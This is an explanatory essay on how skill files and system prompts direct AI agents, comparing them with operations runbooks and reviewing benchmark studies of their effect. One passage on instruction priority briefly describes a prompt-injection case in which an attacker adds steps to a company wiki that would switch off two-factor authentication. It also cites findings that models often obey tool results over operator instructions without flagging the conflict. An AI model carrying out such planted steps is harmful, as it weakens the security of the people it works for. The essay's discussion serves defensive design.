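# Natural-language procedures for AI agents and what runbook practice teaches

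## Runbooks, skill files and system prompts

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action. People direct agents largely through procedures, which are steps and conditions written in ordinary language. Most procedures take the form of a system prompt or a skill file. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before any user's message. A skill file is a document that the agent opens when a task matches the file's description.

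Staff in computer operations, nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and hospitals have written procedures for one another for decades, since long before AI agents existed. They have learned a good deal about how these procedures fail, how they go out of date and how people bypass them. The runbook, which comes from computer operations, is the most similar to the skill file.

### What a runbook is and who uses it

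A runbook is a written procedure for operating or repairing a computer system. *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures*, a customer guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, includes a template. It has a header listing the runbook's purpose, the tools and special permissions it needs, its author, the date of the last update and a person to contact when things go wrong, followed by numbered steps. AWS also recommends including guidance on handling errors and having a colleague of the author run the procedure before anyone relies on it. In the guide's invented example, a retailer's staff change the structure of a database by hand during software releases. Two teams wrote the steps down as a checklist, added a section on errors and posted it on the company wiki.

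Many people who open a runbook are on call, meaning they have agreed to respond if a system fails during a set period. Google's *On-Call* gives five minutes as a realistic response time for a network outage that is costing the company revenue. When Google engineers create an automated alert, they usually write a matching entry that tells the recipient how serious the alert is, what it affects, how to look for the cause and which actions might limit the damage. By contrast, *Alert Playbook Management*, a page in the software company GitLab's staff handbook, admits that the company's runbooks had tended to be architecture documents or collections of loosely related links, which gave engineers little help in working out what an alert meant.

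These Google engineers mostly work in site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of having software engineers run large computer services. The *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE, written by the group's founder, defines it as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". Google caps operational work, such as tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks, at half of an SRE's time. SREs spend the rest writing software, much of it meant to make the manual work unnecessary. SRE teams therefore depend on runbooks in an emergency but generally prefer to replace them with code.

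AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* uses "playbook" only for guides to finding the cause of an incident, after which a runbook often supplies the fix. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, treats the two words as synonyms, and "runbook" covers both here. Rees also warns that no runbook can be complete, and she advises leaving out what every team member learns in onboarding. That advice is good for human readers, but an agent has not been through the team's onboarding. Even if it knows a great deal about databases in general, it does not know which of two servers with similar names matters.

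### How the text reaches the model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its tool calls. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write the agent's loop as

o<sub>t</sub> → r<sub>t</sub> → a<sub>t</sub> → o<sub>t+1</sub>

where o<sub>t</sub> is what the agent observes at step t, r<sub>t</sub> its reasoning and a<sub>t</sub> the action it takes, which leads to the next observation. In practice the model writes out a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the conversation, and then the harness calls the model again with the longer conversation. This goes on until the model ends its turn. The text that the model receives at each call is its context. Apart from what training has left in the model, it has nothing else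 to go on. Context is finite, and engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The system prompt is in the context at every call, whether or not it is relevant to the task. That makes it a good place for a rule such as "never delete customer data", but not for a forty-line procedure needed twice a year.

Skill files get round the problem by loading in stages. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. In Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, its engineers follow one skill, for working with PDF documents, through the whole sequence:

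1. At startup the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt.
2. A user asks for help with a PDF form. The model judges that the PDF skill is relevant and calls a tool to read the body of its SKILL.md file into the context.
3. The body refers to an attached file of instructions on filling in forms, and the model reads that as well. For a different PDF task it could leave the file unopened.
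4. The agent gets on with the task. If it needs the list of fields in the form, it can run an attached script that extracts them, without reading either the script or the PDF into its context.

The *Specification* for the Agent Skills standard puts the first stage, which loads names and descriptions, at about 100 tokens per skill and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the body. An agent with fifty skills therefore always carries about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions. Loading all fifty bodies at the maximum recommended size would take about 250,000 tokens.

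The drawback of this saving is that the body of an unselected skill never reaches the model. An engineer with one runbook entry per alert knows which page to open, but an agent has to choose a skill from a sentence or two of description, so the description matters more than its length suggests. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. The better version names the operations (extracting text, filling forms, merging files) and the words in a request that should trigger the skill.

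A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. That file opens with a block of labelled fields, two of which are required.

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Up to 64 characters: lowercase letters, digits and single hyphens, with no hyphen at either end. Must match the folder's name |
| `description` | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
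| `license` | No | The name of a licence, or of an attached licence file |
| `compatibility` | No | Up to 500 characters on what the skill needs, such as a product, software packages or network access |
| `metadata` | No | Any further labels and values, such as an author or a version number |
| `allowed-tools` | No | Tools that the skill may use without further approval. Experimental, and support varies between agents |

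The body follows the fields and uses Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks). The author may write it in any form, but the standard recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. Scripts, reference documents and templates can go in subfolders.

The AWS template has header fields for the author, the date of the last update and the emergency contact. Skill files have no dedicated fields for these. A skill author can put them under `metadata`, but the file is valid without them.

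Zhou and colleagues define a skill more abstractly, as a triple S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is a set of auxiliary resources, and C is the conditions under which the skill applies. In a SKILL.md folder, these correspond to the body, the attached files and, mostly, the description. The definition helps to separate skills from tools. A tool gives the agent a single operation, such as querying a database, while a skill adds knowledge of when to run the query, what to do first, what tends to go wrong, and how to tell that the job is finished. The largest platform in the survey lists more than 700,000 skills. Because some skills may be malicious, Anthropic advises installing them only from trusted sources.

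### Whose instructions come first

An agent's context mixes text from several authors, and model developers publish an intended order of priority among them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, ranks fixed root rules first, then OpenAI's own system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context alone can override. What most people call the system prompt is usually the developer's message in this scheme. Tool results and quoted documents have no authority unless a higher-priority instruction delegates some to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a looser order of trust, from Anthropic to operators to users, and treats instructions inside documents or tool results as information for the model to weigh.

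Skill files fit this scheme awkwardly. A developer or user installs the skill on purpose, yet in Anthropic's own example its body arrives as the result of a file-reading call, through the lowest-ranking channel. Its authority is presumably delegated by whoever installed it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the October 2025 version of the Model Spec clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. But in one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki, and an attacker has added steps that switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm.

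### The restore procedure

The following skill file covers a routine but risky job, restoring a database from a backup.

```markdown
---
name: restore-database
description: Restores a database from backup. Use when a ticket
  asks to recover a database or return it to an earlier time.
metadata:
  version: "1.0"
---

# Restore a database from backup

1. Confirm that the ticket names the database and the time to
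   restore to.
2. Check that the backup is complete.
3. Take a snapshot of the present state.
4. Get the on-call engineer's approval.
5. Run the restore script, `scripts/restore.sh`.
6. Compare row counts with the backup's manifest.
7. Switch traffic to the restored database.
8. Record the outcome in the ticket.
```

Without its top block, this would look like a runbook. The ticket is the written request for the work. The snapshot in step 3 copies the database in its damaged state, so step 5 can be reversed if someone has picked the wrong backup. OpenAI's Model Spec includes the same precaution in its general advice for agents, which is to back up state before an irreversible step. The manifest in step 6 lists what the backup should contain, with the number of rows in each table, so a mismatch suggests that data is missing. Users don't work with the restored copy until step 7.

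The file is short and has gaps. It gives no instructions for when the row counts differ or the on-call engineer does not answer, and it does not specify how much freedom the agent has within each step.

### An instruction that is also the standard

A text like this is a behaviour specification, a description of what a system should do that is separate from whatever makes the system do it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's own specification as "an interface, not an implementation" and as a target to train toward and evaluate against. OpenAI does not claim that its models already comply. It says they fall short because training can lag behind the text or teach something that conflicts with it, because no training covers every situation, and because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations.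 Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude in *Claude’s Constitution*.

The restore procedure is in a weaker position than either of those documents, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on what they have written, while nobody has trained a model on this particular file. The model first reads it when it opens the file during the task. If the third line of the script in step 5 takes a snapshot, the computer always runs that line before the fourth, whereas a model following a prose procedure will probably, but not certainly, take the snapshot its third step calls for. The `allowed-tools` field does not change this, since it pre-approves tools but doesn't check whether the agent used them or in what order.

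Tests suggest that models do not reliably follow the intended order of priority among instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed while varying where each instruction appeared and who appeared to have sent it. In one trial, the operator's policy, the repository's settings, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different style of capitalisation, and one small model followed the tool result. Across the Qwen models, a family with public weights, an operator's instruction placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later text. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained on the hierarchy, it won most of the conflicts in which the models acted on one of the instructions. These conflicts may be hard for anyone supervising an agent to notice, since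 keyword searches suggest that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict.

These were open-weight models of up to 122 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial systems may well do better. However, *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports that frontier models were only around 40% accurate on 853 tasks with up to twelve levels of privilege. That is a harsher test than most agents face. Still, agents only tend to follow written steps, so a team can't be sure that an agent will carry out step 4 just because it is in the file.

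After the run, a reviewer can compare the same eight lines with the trace, the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, to check whether each step happened, in order and within its limits. This measures procedural compliance, which is separate from whether the database was restored intact. An agent can skip the snapshot and still restore the database correctly, or complete all eight steps and restore the wrong data because the ticket named the wrong time. Since the agent and the reviewer rely on the same text, a vague line such as "Check that the backup is complete" leaves the agent unsure what to check and the reviewer unsure whether the agent checked it.

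Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, but that rules often don't cover every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. They generally prefer to cultivate judgement, except where errors are serious enough that predictability matters more. Overwriting a production database looks like one of those cases.

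### Staleness and practice drift

A procedure can stop matching the work it describes in two ways, and people tend to call both "drift". AWS lists letting runbooks "drift out of sync with system changes" among its common mistakes. This is better called staleness, because the system has changed while the text has stayed the same. Suppose the database team adopts a new backup format whose manifest no longer includes row counts. Step 6, which used to be correct, is now impossible to carry out, even though nobody has edited the file.

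In practice drift, people gradually depart from a procedure while its text stays the same. Suppose the snapshot in step 3 takes forty minutes and has never been needed. An engineer skips it on a busy night, a colleague hears about it, and by spring hardly anyone takes it, even though the step is still sound.

An agent that starts every run with no memory of the last one cannot pick up a habit in quite this way. Its behaviour can still change while the procedure stays the same if the vendor replaces the model, a developer adds a line about speed to the system prompt, or the harness starts saving notes between sessions.

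The two problems need different checks. Comparing traces with the text will catch practice drift, but it can miss staleness entirely. If `restore.sh` still points to a retired server, an agent may follow the procedure exactly and produce a trace that matches the text, even though the restore is useless. Catching this requires comparing the text with the system. The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. Once the manifest has lost its row counts, everyone will skip step 6, and a reviewer who sees only the skipped step may blame carelessness and leave the file as it is.

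## Whether a written procedure helps

### Evidence from people

The common claim that runbooks make repairs about three times faster goes back to the opening chapter of Google's book on SRE. According to the chapter, recording best practices in a playbook beforehand produces "roughly a 3x improvement" over "winging it", measured by mean time to repair, the average time a team takes to restore a failed system.

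He introduces the figure with "we have found" and gives no data for it, though Google may well have had internal records to support it. He doesn't say how many incidents Google compared, over what period, or who decided which responses counted as winging it. The only citation in the passage is for a definition of reliability. Some of the gain may also come from practice rather than the playbook, since the chapter goes on to praise "the practiced on-call engineer armed with a playbook" and Google's engineers rehearse emergencies in role-playing exercises.

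In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied incidents at Microsoft, where engineers had written more than 50,000 "troubleshooting guides", the company's name for runbooks. For four months they recorded which runbooks engineers clicked on while handling incidents, which let them link about 4,800 runbooks to thousands of incidents. Incidents serious enough to page an engineer at once took a mean of about 13 hours to mitigate with a linked runbook and about 19 hours without one.

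Six hours is a large difference, but the runbooks may not have caused it. Runbooks mostly deal with "known unknowns", as Lindsey (2020) puts it in *If You're Doing Runbooks, Do Them Well*. A familiar fault is probably quicker to fix with or without a runbook, while a new kind of fault has no runbook to click on and takes longer because it is new. Teams that keep good runbooks may also have better monitoring and more experienced staff. Severity doesn't explain the gap, since the means were still about 13 and 18 hours for incidents at the second-highest severity level.

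The bias could also run the other way. An engineer who has fixed the same fault ten times may not bother to open the runbook, which would put some very quick repairs in the group without one. A click also doesn't prove that anyone followed the steps. Microsoft would have had to withhold runbooks from some incidents at random to settle the matter.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, another Google publication, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to argue that mean times to recovery and mitigation are poorly suited to judging improvements. A few very long incidents can shift a mean by hours, which casts doubt on both Google's threefold figure and Microsoft's six hours.

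Microsoft's engineers used their runbooks but also complained about them. Nearly half of the 4,800 runbooks had at least two linked incidents, and one had 184. Shetty and colleagues sorted 428 items of feedback, of which 367 came with a thumbs-down. About 32% concerned missing information, 13% broken links, 11% incorrect content, 7% outdated content and another 7% empty pages. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how many runbooks were bad. The outdated share probably understates staleness, since each item got only one label and readers often first notice that a page is stale when they find a dead link or a command that no longer works.

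Lindsey warns that an inaccurate runbook is sometimes more dangerous than none, and that teams put inexperienced people on call for systems they don't understand because "runbooks exist". Based on the evidence from people, accurate runbooks probably help with recurring problems, but nobody in these sources has measured the benefit well.

### Two benchmarks with different answers

The missing experiment is easy to run with agents. In a paired run, a tester gives the same model the same task twice, in the same harness, and changes only the procedure. Unlike a human engineer, the agent can start the second attempt with no memory of the first.

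Two benchmarks apply this method to skill files on a large scale. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit, while *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost none. Their designs differ in several important ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 87, across eight fields | 980 software requirements, ten for each skill |
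| Source of the tasks | Contributors submitted them and reviewers selected them | A prompted model derived them from each skill's text |
| Skills | From the top quarter for quality | 98 public skills from a marketplace |
| How the agent gets the skill | It finds and opens the skill itself | The tester loads the skill by command |
| Combinations of model and harness | 18 | 4 |
| Runs per task and condition | 3 | 1 |
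| Score | Share of runs that pass the task's tests | Average share of checks passed |
| Without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| With skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

In SkillsBench, every one of the 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Since a strong model has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain, which is the share of the remaining failures that the skills removed:

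g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness, for example, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, which is 15.8 of a possible 48.5 points, or a normalised gain of 32.6%. Natural science tasks gained most on average (28.8 points), while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Older citations give different numbers because the benchmark has changed. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports a rise from 24.3% to 40.6%, with scores falling on 16 of 84 tasks.

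The selection of tasks is a big caveat. Reviewers accepted 87 of 400 submissions, and their criteria ruled out tasks that an agent could solve without procedural guidance. The skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the team's quality scale, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario. Their 16.6-point gain measures how much good skills help on tasks that reviewers kept partly because skills help with them.

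Han and colleagues started from the skills instead. For each of their 98 skills, they generated ten requirements in a real code repository, ran each with and without the skill, and averaged the differences. They then applied a sign-flip test. If a skill has no effect, each of its ten differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test counts how many of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. By this test, four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect.

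Some of those six effects may be false alarms. The threshold for each skill allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, so testing 98 useless skills would produce about five. Two of the six look real, because their effects were large and went in the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the average from 59.6% to 77.3%, and a skill on a style of concurrent programming in Python lowered it from 83.2% to 66.2%.

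The traces show that the Viper skill worked by getting the agent to use the library, which provides behaviour that the requirements called for. With the skill, the agent used the library in all 40 runs. Without it, the agent used the library in 20 and otherwise tended to write its own configuration loader, which passed the agent's own tests but failed the benchmark's. A skill for a testing tool called Vitest helped in a similar way, but for only one combination of model and harness. GPT-5.4-mini in OpenAI's Codex harness installed the tools needed to run the tests in four cases out of ten without the skill and in all ten with it. The other three combinations already installed them nearly every time, so they had little need for the skill.

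Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on what the agent would have done anyway. The Vitest traces are good evidence for this, but the paper's headline statistic is weaker evidence. With the model held fixed, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helpful and harmful across two harnesses. But most of the effects were close to zero and each came from single runs, so random variation alone would cause many such switches.

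The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than they seem to. A skill can't add much where the agent already succeeds, and in a third of the pairs in SWE-Skills-Bench both runs passed every check. In another 36%, though, both runs failed the same checks, so the skills often didn't supply what the agent was missing. A team should probably expect something nearer to Han's result if it installs a popular skill for ordinary programming, but it can hope for something nearer to Li's if its experts write down a specialised method that the model keeps getting wrong.

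Neither benchmark matches normal use very well. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes another, on the grounds that testers usually hand-pick the right skill and give it to an agent with no memory of earlier work. It would compare no skill, a chosen skill and automatic selection from an installed library, each with and without memory. The published version has no results yet.

### How a relevant skill does harm

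An average effect near zero can hide harm. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in earlier versions of the same two benchmarks. They added similar public skills to each task, bringing the total to as many as six, and ran every task with Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness.

One way to check whether a skill caused a failure is to compare two runs. The target run uses the suspected skill, and the reference run uses either no skill or a different skill on the same subject. Both runs have the same task, model, harness, starting files and tests. If the target run fails and the reference run passes, the skill may have caused the wrong result, and the pair is called a candidate functional failure.

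If both runs pass, the skill may still have made the work more expensive. Writing r<sub>tok</sub> for the target run's token use divided by the reference run's, and r<sub>time</sub> for the same ratio of running times, a pair counts as a cost regression when

min(r<sub>tok</sub>, r<sub>time</sub>) > 1 and max(r<sub>tok</sub>, r<sub>time</sub>) > 2

To qualify, a run must use more tokens and take more time, and at least one of the two must more than double. A run with 1.3 times the tokens and 2.4 times the time qualifies, but one that uses three times the tokens and finishes sooner does not, because the user has saved time in exchange for the extra tokens.

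These rules produced 665 candidates. Dong and colleagues discarded duplicates, unclear cases and failures that seemed to be caused by the tests, which left 125 functional failures and 182 cost regressions, 307 cases in total. This is a count of collected cases, not a rate, so it doesn't show how often skills do harm.

The evidence that skills caused these failures is also weaker than "skill-induced" suggests. Suppose an agent passes a certain task half the time, whichever skill it reads. Six runs with six different skills would then include at least one pass and one failure 97% of the time, and the rule would flag a harmless skill. The team relied on manual inspection to remove such cases. Only 38 of the 125 functional failures are compared with a run without any skill. The other 87 are compared with a run in which a different skill worked better. In most of those 87, the agent had presumably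 failed without a skill too, since the team used the no-skill comparison whenever both kinds were available.

Still, the cases show how skills can go wrong. In 46 of the 125 functional failures, the agent got a required element wrong, and in 36 it left one out. In 24 it put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 the skill led it to work in a different software environment from the one the tests used. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent with the suspect skill calculated the plain ratio, so every value was a hundred times too small. Another task required several adjustable settings, including one for the model. The skill's example showed all of them except the model setting, and the agent left that one out.

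Han and colleagues describe the same problem with file locations. Their task named a folder for four new workflow files. The skill had a template for almost the same kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder, and the agent followed it. The agent passed every check without the skill but scored 12.5% with it.

An agent copies from a skill when the example resembles the task closely enough that the differences are easy to miss. It is unlikely to copy from a skill that is obviously about something else. Only two of the 125 failures came from a skill that should not have applied at all. That figure partly reflects the study's design, since Dong and colleagues added only skills whose descriptions closely resembled the original's, and the agent could decline to load them. An agent might do worse with a carelessly assembled library.

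The restore procedure has the same weakness. Suppose an auditor files a ticket for a copy of the customer database as it stood last Tuesday. The skill's description covers requests to return a database "to an earlier time", so the agent loads it and follows the steps. The first six do little damage, but step 7 switches live traffic to week-old data, even though the auditor only asked for a copy.

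Most of the 182 cost regressions occurred because the agent did more work. Extra procedure caused 114 of them, including 67 from repeated testing and checking after the main work was done. Another 46 came from the length of the text in context, and 22 from repairing software dependencies that the skill had introduced.

Some of that extra checking may be worthwhile. The cost rule covers only pairs in which both runs passed, so it leaves out every case where a check made the difference between passing and failing. By this measure, the snapshot in step 3 of the restore procedure would count as waste whenever someone picked the right backup, even though it is needed for the times when someone picks the wrong one.

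### What a procedure changes in the agent's work

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated what a skill does when it works. They turned records of agents' earlier attempts at a task into either a skill file or a "workflow memory", a cleaned-up account of the attempts. Across 528 matched sets of three runs, agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 59.1% with neither and 55.9% with the workflow memory.

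The clearest result is that a distilled procedure beat the raw history it came from, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 0.8 to 11.4 points. The procedure's advantage over providing neither is only 2.8 points, and an interval of similar width around it would include zero.

A language model acting as judge also labelled how each skill had affected the run. In 65.7% of cases the skill worked as a "procedural anchor", giving the agent an order of steps, a sequence of tools or a set of checks. It supplied knowledge that the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without a skill to 0.2% with one, and mismatched output formats fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. The rates of choosing a wrong algorithm (8.3% to 7.4%) and of checking work without running it (12.5% to 11.7%) barely changed. Skills also introduced a new problem,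 with the agent misapplying or ignoring the guidance in 10.0% of runs.

The low figure for missing knowledge may not apply to other skills, because these came from agents' own attempts and could hardly contain much that an agent couldn't discover. The experts who wrote the SkillsBench skills could draw on their own training, and Li and colleagues saw the largest gains in specialised fields. Neither study was designed to measure how much a skill helps by supplying local facts, such as which server is live.

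The source of a procedure affected whether it helped. On one set of command-line tasks, Codex succeeded 59% of the time without a skill, 75% with a skill distilled from five successful attempts, and 52% with one distilled from five failed attempts. This may help explain why agents in SkillsBench that wrote their own skills did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with none. Li and colleagues had told the agents to write the skills without solving the task first. Some agents confidently wrote wrong instructions, and in other cases the agent meant to use the skill files never found them.

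### A fixed table of rules against model agents

Few of these tasks resemble being on call, where several things break at once and time is short. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark closer to that job in *SRE-Marathon*. They ran three applications made of many small services and introduced about sixty faults over an hour, with roughly six active at any moment. Every two minutes the agent received the alerts so far and had 110 seconds to act. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes.

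An agent earns a third of a fault's credit for linking it to the right alerts, another third for naming the responsible service and component, and the last third for repairing it in time. Later stages count only if the earlier ones succeeded:

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Here a, b and c are each 1 if the agent succeeded at the corresponding stage and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation. The agent therefore scores two-thirds for a fault it diagnosed but did not repair.

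One of the ten methods, "Runbook", was a fixed set of rules with no language model. It came second with a score of 33.5. The winner, Keep-agent, scored 41.3. It uses fixed rules to group the alerts, then calls a model once to diagnose the fault and plan a repair. The other methods, including the general-purpose agents Codex and Claude Code, scored between 3.7 and 28.0.

The rule table came second, but nearly all of the points came from diagnosis, since no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Users had about 11% more failed or slow requests with the rule table than in a run with no intervention. The "runbook" here is also code, and Tian and colleagues did not test whether a model does better with a prose runbook in its context, the comparison a team writing skill files would most want.

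The test conditions were also hard for the models. The team used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on a budget of under $8 a run. One ordinary agent scored 25.4 in the full test but 38.9 when it faced only five faults. Stronger models with more time would probably do better. Even so, the best design used rules for routine sorting and the model only for diagnosis and planning.

### When to write one

A team can start by giving the agent the task several times without a procedure and reading the traces. If the agent does the task properly each time, the team should usually not write a procedure. A skill file would use tokens, need maintenance and give the agent one more example to copy in the wrong situation.

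The exception is a step that can be skipped without any visible effect on the result. The restore file should include the snapshot and the engineer's approval even if the agent restores the database perfectly without the file. Benchmarks that score only outcomes wouldn't reveal the need for these steps, but the agent can't guess that this team requires approval, and the harm from one missing snapshot could outweigh the benefit of every successful run.

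A procedure is most worth writing when unaided runs keep failing at the same point and someone can say beforehand what the agent should do there. For the restore, the procedure might give the script's location or mention that this company's manifests list row counts. The author should work from a successful run and leave out most of what the agent already does well. The procedure should also say when it does not apply. A line excluding copies for audit or analysis would have covered the auditor's ticket.

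The text and the model's judgement are not enough to guarantee a step that has to happen every time, such as the approval in step 4. The harness should refuse to run `restore.sh` until the approval is on record. Some tasks are also so predictable that they need no judgement. Rees argues, in Stolarsky and Woo's collection *97 Things Every SRE Should Know* (2020), that a playbook with exact steps for an exact circumstance ought to be a script. If the same faulty job deletes the same rows every week, the team should fix the job.

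In the hardest cases, the runs fail differently each time, or the agent's reasoning is wrong in a way that nobody can correct in advance, and more steps are unlikely to help. In the same collection, Lindsey observes that runbooks have diminishing returns as incidents become more novel, and suggests a minimal runbook that isolates or restarts whatever is broken and, if that fails, calls for help. When a backup is damaged in a way the manifest doesn't show, the useful instruction for an agent is to stop before step 7 and wake the on-call engineer.

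## Writing the steps and deciding how tightly they bind

### What makes a step hard to follow

The easiest mistake in writing a procedure is to include steps that only the author can carry out. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence, from a line-by-line review of 92 Microsoft runbooks for anything that would cause problems for an agent.

The runbooks came from nine teams that run busy services, and engineers had used them often in recent months. The shortest had three steps and the longest about thirty. Two people labelled each runbook independently, a researcher and a site reliability engineer where possible. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

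κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of labels on which the two labellers agreed, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The labellers reached 0.78 overall. They agreed most about database instructions (0.85) and least about clarity (0.72), which is more subjective.

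| Category | Share of issues | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and precision | 37.4% | No description of the action, or a condition that nobody can measure |
| Database instructions | 27.2% | A query with fixed values, such as a time range, that should change with each incident |
| Data flow | 20.4% | No indication of where an input comes from |
| Presentation and structure | 9.9% | Poor formatting |
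| Control flow | 5.1% | No way to tell which step comes next |

"Check that the backup is complete", the second step of the restore procedure, has both of the commonest faults.

These percentages don't reflect how much harm each issue does. A single wrong "go to step 7" could do more damage than a dozen vague sentences. Still, the result fits the complaints Microsoft's engineers had filed about their runbooks, where missing information was the most frequent problem.

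According to Mao and colleagues, a step normally has a title, a description with any commands, an expected outcome, and a rule for choosing the next step from that outcome. The runbook also needs termination points, and reaching one doesn't always mean the problem is solved. In their example runbook for drops in a service's availability, the engineer can stop after recognising a known fault, rolling back a recent code change, transferring the ticket to the team that runs another service, or finding nothing conclusive and calling in a colleague. If the author writes only the successful ending, an agent has to improvise the others.

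The team also gave its writing rules to a language model and asked it to mark the faults in the same 92 runbooks. The model found 78% of the issues that people had labelled, and 85% of its marks were right, which is good enough for a first review. It is harder to tell whether clearer writing makes agents more successful. In tests on real incidents, StepFly completed about 94% of runs with GPT-4.1. Experienced engineers had already rewritten the 15 runbooks involved, but StepFly also compiles the steps into a graph that a scheduler enforces, so the result can't be attributed to the writing alone.

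### Faults in public skill files

Skill files are a little over a year old, and most already break much of the published advice on how to write them. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) studied 238 files from a public marketplace, each from a different popular code repository.

They first sorted the sections of each file by content, which gave 13 broad components and 44 narrower ones. Task instructions appeared in 74.4% of files, introductory material in 63.5% and pointers to references in 57.1%. Only 18.5% had a section on handling errors and 10.5% had one on ambiguous situations; the restore procedure has neither. Those two percentages are probably a little low, because the team classified text by section heading and could have missed a line about errors under another heading.

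Hong and colleagues then collected advice from 29 web pages and kept the 26 recommendations that most of the relevant pages supported. Failing to follow a recommendation counted as a "smell", a software engineering term for a feature that suggests poor quality without proving it. Scripts detected five of the smells and a language model detected the other 21. Only one of the 238 files had no smells, and the average file had 10.5. In 94% of files, nothing discouraged the agent from talking itself out of a required step. In 77%, the agent had no way to ask a person for help, and in 69% it had no validation step.

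The "over 99%" figure is less alarming than it sounds. Twenty of the 26 smells are omissions, so a short file has some by default, even if it doesn't need what is missing. A ten-line file on commit message format, for example, hardly needs a progress tracker. The rates for individual smells are also rough. When people labelled 53 files by hand, they found badly placed warnings in 57% of them, while the detector reported the same smell in 81% of the full set. For missing output templates, the figures were 57% by hand and 25% by detector. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much each smell affects an agent's work.

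The "Series of Commands" smell, found in 62% of files, is arguably not a fault. It means prescribing exact steps in a fixed order, with no room for the agent to adapt, and an author may want that for a database restore.

Authors rarely removed smells from their files. Hong and colleagues followed the 142 files that had changed at least once, covering 1,199 versions over 35 weeks, and found no sign that any smell became rarer. The other 96 files had not changed since publication. Authors may not know the advice, or they may have seen no harm from ignoring it.

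A much larger study suggests the high rate isn't an accident of the sample. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 files from 20,556 repositories, popular or not. They found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files and an average of 2.5 per file. With looser or stricter thresholds, the share of files with a defect stayed between 88.8% and 94.6%. Both this study and Hong's find that departures from published advice are nearly universal, but because most of their checks differ, that agreement doesn't extend to which departures are common.

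Zhang and colleagues' result mixes serious faults with cosmetic ones, so they warn against reading it as "92% of skills are broken". The second most common defect they found, in 44.3% of files, is repeating the skill's name as a heading. Anthropic does this in its own teaching example, where a skill named `pdf-processing` begins with the heading "PDF Processing".

The most common defect, a description that omits when to use the skill, matters more because the description is all an agent has to choose by. This defect appears in 52.3% of files. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of poor descriptions with a keyword search over 20,000 skills. The right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description passed the checks and 82.6% of the time if it did not. Agents choose with a language model rather than by matching keywords, so the gap in practice could be smaller or larger.

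They also read 419 defect-free skills from popular repositories and found two styles. A skill for checking changes to React, a library for building web interfaces, has 24 lines of commands and common mistakes. One from Discourse, a discussion platform, has 220 lines divided into eight phases, with conditions the agent must meet before moving on. Good skills of both kinds mostly recorded how a particular project does things and left out general programming knowledge.

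### What makes guidance usable

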